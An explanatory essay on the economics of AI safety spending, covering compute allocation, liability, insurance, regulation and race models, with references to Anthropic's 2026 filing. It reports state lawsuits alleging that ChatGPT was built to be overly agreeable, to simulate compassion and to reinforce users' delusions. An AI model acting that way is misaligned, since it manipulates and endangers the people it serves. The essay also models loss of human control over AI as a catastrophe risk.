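| Annual revenue | Tests | Monitoring | Total as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $15 million | $8 million | 23% |
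| $1 billion | $15 million | $80 million | 9.5% |
| $10 billion | $15 million | $800 million | 8.15% |

The smallest firm spends nearly twice as much on tests as on monitoring, while the largest spends over fifty times as much on monitoring as on tests. The small firm therefore has most to gain from cheaper or shared tests. The large one would willingly spend $50 million on engineering that halved its monitoring overhead, because that would save it $400 million a year, whereas the same project would save the small firm only $4 million a year. A large firm can thus turn part of a per-use cost into a fixed one, then spread that fixed cost over more use as it grows.

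In practice, the cost of testing would probably rise somewhat with a firm's size, since a larger firm tends to sell more products to more kinds of customer. Delay also costs a larger firm more. If a new model would raise two firms' profits by the same percentage, a week's delay costs the one with $10 billion of revenue roughly a hundred times as much as the one with $100 million.

### Taking the compute from customers or from research

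A lab that cannot quickly get more chips has to take compute for extra safety work from its other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether that compute should come from serving customers or from capability research. The lab in the model starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator then chooses a new split that minimises the chance of a catastrophe, while limiting how much service customers lose and how late new capabilities arrive.

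The model covers an 18-month period in which AI progresses from automating programming to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, meaning the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't happened yet, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)F′]e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model, F′ is how fast it rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The h term is the risk of having a model with capability F for another month, and the k term is the risk of making a more capable one. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

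Taking compute from research slows all later research, whereas taking it from customers leaves the research timetable unchanged. Halving the research share delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months, partly because the lab's stock of chips doubles every six months. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models. Customers get better models later, and they wait longer for the chips that research would have released at the end of the period.

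Gan allows customers to lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, about two months' worth. If the shares of compute stay constant throughout and all the extra safety compute comes from customers, safety's share can be 14.8% instead of 5%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Spending the safety compute early lowers it further, to 51% under the best such plan, which starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. Knowledge gained early protects against all the later risk, and customers lose less because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage.

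The same approach lowers a 25% chance of catastrophe to 14%. This is a smaller drop in percentage points than the fall from 75% to 51%, but the cumulative hazard H falls by just under half in both cases.

Whether taking compute from research or from customers removes more hazard per unit of service lost depends on how many of the research chips customers can use once the period ends. If customers can use all of them immediately, delay causes a large loss of service, and it is better to take compute from customers. If customers can use none of them, it is better to take compute from research. At this budget the choice matters little, because allowing cuts to research improves the best plan by less than one percentage point.

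Taking the compute from research also becomes the better choice if research starts with more than 64% of compute, because losing one percentage point from a larger share slows progress less. Gan checks this against Anthropic's registration statement for its share offering. At least 62% of the company's compute spending in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to uses other than serving paying customers. The later figure favours taking the compute from research, but it includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could still be below 64%.

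The probabilities are assumptions built into the model. Both the 75% and the assumed value of safety research come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan reads the example as meaning that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. If safety research were a tenth as productive, slowing capability research would reduce the hazard by less than taking the same compute from customers. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the period does. The ranking of the two sources of compute is more reliable than the risk figures, because it stays the same if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%.

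The model contains no prices, and the lab in it has no aims of its own. A real lab would count the revenue it lost by serving customers less, and might see a month's delay in research as a threat to its survival. Dean and Larsen count delay as a benefit because they want to slow AI development. They would take compute from capability research and give much of it to customers, whose share of compute rises from 19% to 51% in their example.

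### Do tight finances reduce care?

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a bad year does not change safety spending, because a firm that can borrow freely still buys every protection that pays for itself. A firm that cannot borrow must weigh safety against other uses of the money. Suppose the firm in the earlier worked example could earn $1.50 from each dollar it invested elsewhere. It would stop buying safety once the next dollar would reduce expected losses by less than $1.50, so it would spend 6.3 instead of 10, and its chance of a breach would rise from 20% to about 24%.

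In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986, comparing each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, which counts against the explanation that good managers achieve both profit and safety.

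The pattern was strongest among small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect among large ones. The contrast was sharper in 1980s data on less serious incidents. A one-point higher margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, while large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. Rose suggests that large companies may have easier access to money, or that inspectors may leave them less freedom to cut corners. The incident figures are weaker evidence than the accident figures because airlines differ in how fully they report incidents.

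In a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, announced by Brigham Young University, Madsen found that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their recent level. Accidents were more likely when profits were near that level, which would be consistent with managers cutting back on safety to reach a target they are close to meeting. If so, a firm close to meeting a revenue target may deserve as much attention as one in financial distress.

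Workplace injuries allow a better test of cause and effect. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies. When a company's debt relative to its assets was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between firms), injuries the following year were 5.6% higher. Injuries had no such link with later debt, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the borrowing.

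Debt could still be a sign of something else, such as dangerous machinery that also makes good collateral. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore used three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- A 2004 law let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- The credit freeze of 2007 and 2008 hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due at that time.
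- Swings in the oil price changed the cash available to the non-oil workplaces of oil producers.

Cohn and Wardlaw used difference-in-differences for the first two events and a close variant for the third. Together, the results imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow lowers injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. The oil test includes only 19 exposed companies, and Cohn and Wardlaw accept that the result of any one test could have other explanations. However, all three tests are unlikely to be biased in the same direction.

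Companies are tempted to cut safety because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure, and because they seldom track what they spend on it. Pressure from lenders also seems to reduce safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became more dangerous after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors pushed them to cut costs.

All these studies measure accidents or injuries, not safety budgets, and they concern physical hazards in older industries. For AI, they suggest watching smaller developers and heavily indebted ones more closely than a rich frontier lab. Anthropic, at least, is not short of cash, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's registration statement as showing $131 billion in hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

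A rich lab can still be short of chips. According to Gan, the same filing states that demand for Anthropic's compute has historically exceeded its capacity. If a chip-hour costs the lab $3 but a waiting customer would pay $6 for it, using that hour for safety testing costs the lab $6 in lost revenue, even though its accounts would show only the $3.

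## How customers, courts, insurers and regulators make a firm pay for harm

In the earlier worked example, a breach causes 400 of harm. A firm spends nothing on safety if it would pay only 25 of that, and 30 if it would pay all of it. The example took the firm's share as given, but in practice it depends on whether customers leave after an accident, whether victims win damages, what insurers charge and what regulators can impose.

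Anthropic's prospectus, which it filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public, is a rough list of such losses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to everybody else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The objection is fair, but a prospectus exists to tell investors what could cost them money, so harm to outsiders matters there only if it could also cost the company money. Companies also list remote risks to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the list is a poor guide to how likely management thinks each event is.

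Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. This legal duty applies whether or not anyone makes the company pay for harm. Directors could use it to justify spending to reduce harm to strangers. But the duty doesn't specify how much weight each side should get, and Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down to investors how much it would give up for safety.

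### Customers who can leave

A customer who has a bad experience can buy elsewhere next time. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) showed that this threat is enough to keep a seller honest only if the seller expects to lose more in future profits than it would gain by cheating now. The price must therefore be far enough above cost to make future sales worth keeping.

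Suppose a careful firm spends $10 per customer each year on safety work that buyers can't see. If it stops, it saves $10 per customer in the first year. If customers then notice and leave for good, it loses the annual profit it made on each of them in every later year. At an interest rate of 10%, that loss is worth ten times the annual profit today. The firm therefore stays careful only if it earns at least $1 a year on each customer, so the threat of losing customers does not deter a firm that sells at cost.

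Klein and Leffler conclude that reliable quality generally requires a price above the perfectly competitive one. By their argument, firms also have a reason to invest in things that lose their value when customers leave, such as a brand. Heavy advertising can therefore signal that a firm will keep its promises, whatever the advertisements contain.

The threat weakens if customers are slow to notice. If the safety work costs s a year, the interest rate is r and customers take n years to notice, the threat works only if the firm's annual profit per customer is at least s[(1 + r)^n − 1]. In the example, the required profit rises from $1 to about $6 if customers take five years and to about $16 if they take ten, and no profit is large enough if they never notice.

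Customers are especially slow to learn how likely a firm is to have a serious accident, because such accidents are rare. A firm with a 1% chance of one each year has a 95% chance of a clean record after five years. If it reduces its safety effort and the annual risk rises to 3%, it still has an 86% chance of a clean record. Buyers react much faster to what affects their daily work. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period of weaker practical quality in its models, data retention problems with its Fable model, and a strong rival model from OpenAI.

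Even a perfectly informed customer may not care about harm to outsiders. A bank that uses an AI model to write code loses nothing when a criminal uses the same model to break into a hospital. The bank might change supplier out of principle or to protect its reputation, but a hospital that never used the model has no purchases to withhold.

Anthropic tells investors that a severe incident could damage customers' trust, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also warns that holding back a model for further testing could hurt its customer relationships and competitive position. Business buyers notice a late model at once but never see the accident that the extra testing prevented.

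### When caution loses customers

A safety policy can also directly offend a customer. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nolan recounts that the company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A federal district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

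Anthropic warns that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the litigation ends. Other customers might delay or drop purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes other risks that the company links to its public positions, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic nevertheless told investors it expects to continue its political advocacy.

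Financial losses encourage safety only if they grow with the harm a firm does, but a firm can also lose money by being cautious. Suppose a firm could avoid $10 million in expected accident losses by forbidding a dangerous use of its product. If the ban also created a 30% chance of losing $50 million in profit from government contracts, it would cost the firm $15 million in expectation. A firm that cared only about profit would not adopt the ban unless it expected to gain more than $5 million in profit from other customers who valued it.

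### What a court can take

Victims who never bought the product can still sue. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than due care, which is the care the court thinks it should have taken.

If courts measure harm correctly and the firm can pay, strict liability and negligence lead to the same safety spending, which is 30 in the worked example. A strictly liable firm spends that much because it bears the whole loss from an accident. Under negligence, the firm spends 30 if the court sets due care at that level, because a firm that meets the standard owes nothing after an accident.

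However, strict liability and negligence give a firm different incentives to sell the product at all. Spending 30 on safety still leaves a 10% chance of a breach, with an expected cost of 40. Suppose the product would earn the firm 50 before these costs and benefit nobody else. The total cost of 70 exceeds that benefit, and a strictly liable firm would abandon the product because it would bear the full cost. Under negligence, the firm would spend 30, owe nothing for any breach that still occurred, and keep 20.

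A court also can't take more than a firm has, which is why the firm with assets of only 25 in the worked example spent nothing on safety. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and companies too poor to pay for the harm they might cause. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might invest too little in safely running a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

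The next table applies Shavell's argument to the worked example, with due care set at 30.

| Firm's assets | Safety spending under strict liability | Safety spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 64 | 6 | 6 |
| 144 | 14 | 30 |
| 225 | 20 | 30 |
| 400 | 30 | 30 |

Negligence does better in the middle of the table because a firm that meets the standard by spending 30 avoids liability. With assets of 144, a firm that ignored the standard would spend 14 and expect to pay another 24 in damages, a total of 38, so meeting the standard is cheaper. With assets of 64, ignoring it costs only 22. A firm switches from ignoring the standard to meeting it when its assets reach 100, a quarter of the harm it could do.

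Safety spending usually reduces the assets victims could claim, but these figures assume, as Shavell does, that it doesn't. A firm that an accident would bankrupt would lose any unspent money in the accident, so each dollar it spends on safety costs it less than a dollar on average. Friehe and Tabbach, in *Judgment Proofness and the Choice between Monetary and Nonmonetary Care*, show that such a firm may spend more on safety than is best for society. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that when care reduces a firm's assets, strict liability leads to more care than negligence, reversing Shavell's ranking. Shavell's ranking still holds in the worked example, but the firm needs assets of 111 instead of 100 before it will meet the standard.

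With $131 billion, Anthropic can pay for most accidents that could plausibly lead to a lawsuit. But that would cover only 13% of a catastrophe that did $1 trillion of damage, and the rest of the company might by then be worth little. A start-up with $50 million would be in the same position after an accident that did about $400 million of damage. Shavell discusses extending liability to others, such as a parent company or the shareholders. This reduces risk if they have their own money at stake and can control what the firm does.

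Even a rich firm avoids paying for part of the harm it causes if some victims never sue or can't prove what caused their harm. If only half the harm leads to a payment, the firm's expected damages fall by half. Slow courts weaken the deterrent further, since a dollar of damages due in ten years is worth only 39 cents today at an interest rate of 10%.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They also allege that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and, in some cases, encourage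 people to harm themselves or others.

The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and to award civil penalties and damages. They also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values. OpenAI replied that it already had protections for younger users, such as parental controls and break reminders, and would keep working with experts to strengthen them.

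Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) explains that the states' suits rest on consumer protection law. A state can generally win such a case by showing that a company misled consumers, without proving that its product caused a particular injury. Families who sue for wrongful death have a harder task because they must show that the company's conduct caused the death, which can be difficult if the person was already ill or had other reasons for despair.

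*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that before the October suits, OpenAI already faced dozens of private suits, as well as suits by Florida in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September. Eight states is still far fewer than the 42 attorneys general who took part in litigation against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in 2023.

Meta's losses give some idea of what such cases can cost. The company lost $942 million to the same legal approach. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the new suits follow Meta's agreement to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. A 5% chance of losing $18 billion is an expected loss of $900 million, sixty times the $15 million cost of tests and specialists in the earlier example.

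A threat of that size could justify a lot of safety work, but mostly work that protects children and keeps the lab's public statements accurate. It gives the lab much less reason to prevent harm that nobody could trace to its models. For example, a hospital whose systems fail after an attack may never learn which model the attacker used.

### When an insurer sets the price

A firm with full liability insurance has less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is, it can restore that reason by setting the premium equal to the probability of an accident multiplied by the amount of cover. Each precaution then lowers the premium by as much as it lowers expected harm.

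A hypothetical firm is strictly liable, has assets of 225 and could cause harm of 400. Its insurer charges just enough to cover the average claim.

| Insurance | Safety spending | Chance of a breach | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 13% | 0 |
| Full cover, insurer sees care | 30 | 10% | 40 |
| Full cover, insurer can't see care | 0 | 40% | 160 |

In the last row, the firm pays the same premium however much safety effort it makes, so it makes none. The insurer expects this and sets the premium accordingly. The public faces three times the risk it would face if the firm had no insurance.

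This firm wouldn't voluntarily buy full cover. Without insurance, it spends 20 and expects to pay 30 in damages, a total of 50. With insurance, it would pay at least 70, because the premium includes harm that victims would otherwise bear. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, and seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that person would never bear. A cautious owner with enough assets might still buy insurance to avoid the risk of ruin.

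Governments can make liability insurance compulsory, as most American states do for car owners. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to improve efforts to reduce risk if insurers can observe care, and to weaken those efforts if insurers can't. Governments can instead require a minimum level of assets, but this can exclude firms that ought to operate. Shavell (1986) gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but does only about $100,000 on average. A rule requiring assets of $2 million would exclude owners who could easily afford the $100,000.

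Insurers find it easier to reward equipment than conduct. An insurer can check that a power station has installed a safety device, but it may struggle to judge how well the company trains its operators. At an AI lab, it could probably confirm that a misuse classifier runs on every conversation and that outside testers examined the latest model. It would have more trouble judging how carefully reviewers read flagged transcripts or how seriously managers took a warning before a launch. Premiums might therefore lead a lab to buy more of the safeguards that are easy to check.

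Insurance also depends on accidents being largely independent. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a $10 million claim each year, an insurer expects about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will rarely see more than twenty. Suppose instead that all 1,000 use the same AI model and a single fault in it would hit them all. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but it now comes from a 1% chance of paying $10 billion at once. An insurer would need far more capital to cover that risk.

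Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted by Nolan, that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. EconoTimes reports that the company also says insurers may lack the expertise.

Insurers can respond to a risk they can't price by writing an exclusion, a clause that removes a type of loss from the policy. If they exclude AI from a lab's policy, the lab has to cover those losses itself again, which gives it a reason to be careful, up to the limit of its assets. But the insurer no longer has a financial reason to inspect the lab's safeguards. If insurers exclude AI from the policies of businesses that use it, those customers have a reason to demand that their AI supplier accept more liability in the contract.

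### Rules before harm, or payment after it

A regulator doesn't have to wait for a victim. It can require tests before release, inspect a firm's records, or stop a product that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that help decide between regulation and liability:

- Knowledge of the risk: liability is better if firms know more than officials, because it lets each firm choose its own precautions.
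- Ability to pay: regulation is better if the harm could exceed the firm's assets.
- Chance of a lawsuit: regulation is better if victims are unlikely to sue, for example because they can't identify who harmed them.
- Administrative cost: liability is often cheaper, because courts deal only with cases in which somebody claims harm, while inspectors have to visit careful firms too.

Labs know much more about their AI models than officials do, which favours liability over regulation. But the damage from the worst accidents could exceed any lab's assets, and many victims of AI-assisted crime would have nobody to sue. The case for regulation is therefore strongest for harm that is catastrophic or untraceable, and weaker when a faulty product injures a customer who knows who sold it.

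Liability and regulation can work better together than either does alone, as Shavell (1983) explains in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Suppose three firms each face the breach function in the worked example. The first has ample assets and could do 100 of harm, so it should spend 10 on safety. The second has ample assets and could do 400, so it should spend 30. The third could also do 400, so it should also spend 30, but it has assets of only 25. Under strict liability alone, the three firms spend 10, 30 and nothing, respectively.

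Without liability, a regulator that can't tell the firms apart might require each to spend 20, which would be too much for the least dangerous firm and too little for the others. If strict liability stays in place, the regulator can set a minimum of 10 instead. The least dangerous firm would spend 10 anyway, the rich and dangerous one still spends 30, and the poor one has to raise its spending to 10.

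In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, both courts and regulators can misjudge whether a firm should have taken precautions. A firm that fears an undeserved judgment may give up an activity that benefits many other people. They find that replacing litigation with regulation can be efficient if the activity's benefits to society exceed the expected harm from a careless firm. An AI company could use this argument to ask for protection from lawsuits in return for following safety rules. The argument is weaker for a product that could do enormous harm, and it depends on regulators being competent.

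### Fines and paperwork

A firm that cares only about profit compares the cost of obeying a rule with the expected penalty for breaking it, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. Suppose a required test costs $10 million and the regulator catches 5% of firms that skip it. If the fine is $50 million, the expected penalty is $2.5 million, so the firm skips the test. The fine would have to exceed $200 million before the firm would run the test. If the regulator caught 20% of violators, any fine above $50 million would be enough.

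A regulator can't always make up for infrequent inspections with larger fines. A company worth $60 million can't pay a $200 million fine, so the judgment-proof problem returns. It can pay $50 million, but a smaller fine deters as much only if violations are caught more often, so the regulator has to rely more on inspection for smaller developers. The regulator can also refuse permission to sell, which works on poor companies as well as rich ones.

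Poor compliance is hardest to detect when a rule concerns the quality of work. Suppose a law requires a lab to test each model for hacking skills and file a report. A thorough search costs $10 million, a superficial one costs $1 million, and either produces a report that satisfies the rule. A lab with no other reason to be thorough will choose the superficial search. Its recorded safety effort rises by $1 million, but the risk may barely change. The risk could even increase if the people who write the report would otherwise have been looking for faults.

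A thorough search for faults also has a legal drawback for the lab. The eight states accuse OpenAI of failing to adequately disclose known risks, and a company can't disclose a fault it never found. If a record of known faults makes a lawsuit more expensive to lose, a lab's lawyers might prefer that its testers look less carefully. A court could counter this by treating a failure to look as negligence, but it would need to know what a competent search should have found.

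Reports still have some value, because a manager who signs one makes a definite claim that a court, an insurer or a dissatisfied employee can later compare with the facts. A regulator can increase that value by having outsiders repeat some of the tests. If they recheck one report in five, and each recheck has a 50% chance of exposing a superficial search, the lab faces a 10% chance of getting caught if it does one. The superficial search saves it $9 million, so a fine of more than $90 million would make the thorough search cheaper on average.

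## How competition and supply chains change the amount of safety

A firm that spends an extra month testing its product gives its rivals a month to overtake it. How much the delay hurts the firm depends on whether its rivals, who face the same decision, also take longer to test. Safety work can also be divided between a firm and its supplier. For example, a travel agency that builds a chatbot on another company's AI model can do some of the safety work itself or leave it to the developer.

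### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds instead, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity can come from hostility, but a market in which the winner takes nearly all the profit would have the same effect.

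Suppose there are two teams, and both know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To win, the follower must choose a safety level below s − Δ. Winning is then worth just under s − Δ to it, because that is the chance that its AI works. Losing is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what a rival's success is worth. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

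s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it would get from losing. At enmity 1, the follower gets nothing from losing, so it would take any chance of success. The leader's safety then falls to 0.2, and its AI causes a disaster four times out of five.

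### More teams and more information

In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than skipping precautions. The next table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ = 2 and enmity 1.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
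| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk partly because they shrink the lead. The average gap between the best two teams is µ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams. When µ = 2, the gap falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. A team without this information improves its chance of winning only slightly by cutting a little safety, but when two teams know they are nearly level, each can see that a small cut would win the race. Either of the other two cases can be the riskier one. With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know everyone's.

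More teams can also make the race safer if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. At µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of five.

The result on information is an objection to requiring labs to report how they divide their compute, because the reports could show rivals how close they are. It is a weaker objection to publishing safety tests, unless the tests also reveal how capable a model is.

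*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the idea that teams become less cautious when they fall behind. An experimental game is weak evidence about companies, though, because one person seldom makes a company's decisions alone.

### Does safety always cost speed?

In the score c − s, each unit of safety offsets a full unit of capability. If it offset only a fraction k of a unit, the score would be c − ks, and the same reasoning would put the leader's safety at Δ/(ke). Halving k therefore doubles the leader's safety, up to the cap of 1. If safety work took no time, the race wouldn't reduce safety.

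Only some safety work slows a lab. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, while a two-week halt in training only causes delay. Suppose the first 0.3 of safety adds no delay because customers demand it anyway, and the rest slows the lab as before. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can reach a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.2. Competition discourages only the safety work that delays the product or takes resources from research, such as long tests before release.

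The race also matters less if coming first is worth less. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market and the rules before committing. They also doubt that AI development has a finish line. If labs are instead competing continually to stay ahead, one that loses a month might make it up later, although it still has a reason to hurry.

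Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms might also wait too long in order to learn from their rivals' experience. Early deployment becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike.

### Racing towards a shared disaster

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team starts with a given capability. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put less into safety and more into speed.

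When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." For example, if AGI were equally likely to go well, earning its builder 60, or badly, losing every firm 100, building it would be worth −20 on average. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −50 on average, so it would rather be the builder.

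When firms get more resources, AGI always arrives sooner on average, but it becomes safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number and more dangerous if there are more. Restricting access to chips could therefore reduce safety in a market with only a few firms.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that credibly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how large this effect might be, using a three-lab version of the takeoff model described earlier. In the model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three, and labs that finish sooner are more likely to become the commercial leader.

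A lab deciding alone would need a larger reduction in hazard to accept a month's delay than a joint planner would. The delay costs the group 0.25% in interest, so a joint planner setting a common rule would accept it if it reduced the total hazard H by more than 0.0025. A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, which triples the required reduction to 0.0075. It would also lose ground to its rivals, which raises the requirement by another 0.075. The lab therefore refuses any month's delay that reduces H by less than about 0.083, which is 33 times the joint planner's threshold.

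Racing labs follow the same path as in the earlier model, which takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three labs adopt a common limit on research, the path takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one lab adopts the limit, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57%, achieving about a quarter of the reduction from the common limit.

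More safety research reduces risk by less than one might expect if labs can still choose their speed. In the model, requiring each lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. The labs respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research and none into serving customers. A real lab would probably not do that, and the model leaves out the revenue it would lose.

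Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls on AI models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in the model it could reduce risk by increasing safety effort but would not slow the race.

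These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan sets the strength of competition so that racing labs choose a 50% research share, so the model can't measure how strong competition really is. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest for leadership explains an average of 44% of the gap between racing and the common rule, rather than 65%. If the risk is below about 12%, no strength of competition leads racing labs to choose the 50% share.

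### When labs can cooperate

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, treat careful development as a collective action problem. They think many AI companies would prefer a safer industry but could lose out if they were careful alone. They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a firm whose caution others don't match, little advantage from exploiting a careful rival, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates.

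An example shows how the conditions work together. Two labs each choose whether to be careful or to hurry. Each gets a payoff of 10 if both are careful and 4 if both hurry. If only one hurries, it gets 9 and the careful lab gets 0. A lab that puts probability p on its rival being careful expects 10p from being careful and 9p + 4(1 − p) from hurrying, so it will be careful only if p is above 80%.

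That threshold falls to 50% after any one of these changes:

- Both labs get 13 instead of 10 when both are careful.
- A lab that is careful alone gets 3 instead of 0.
- A lab that hurries alone gets 6 instead of 9.
- Both labs get 1 instead of 4 when both hurry.

But if the payoff from hurrying alone were 12, no amount of trust would be enough. An auditor who could confirm that a rival was keeping its promises would raise p, while a penalty for breaking them would reduce the gain from hurrying. Askell and colleagues suggest measures of both kinds, along with joint research and correcting misconceptions about AI development. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

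### An AI provider and its business customers

Most businesses that use AI aren't racing to build the most powerful model. Tsoy models one AI provider and several competing businesses that buy access to its AI, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation or lead to a fine. The setup excludes catastrophic risks. In it, extra safety training never makes the AI less useful, whereas the race model has a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

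The model has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its AI.
2. Each business customer bargains with the provider over an access fee.
3. Each customer decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The customers compete by choosing how much to sell.

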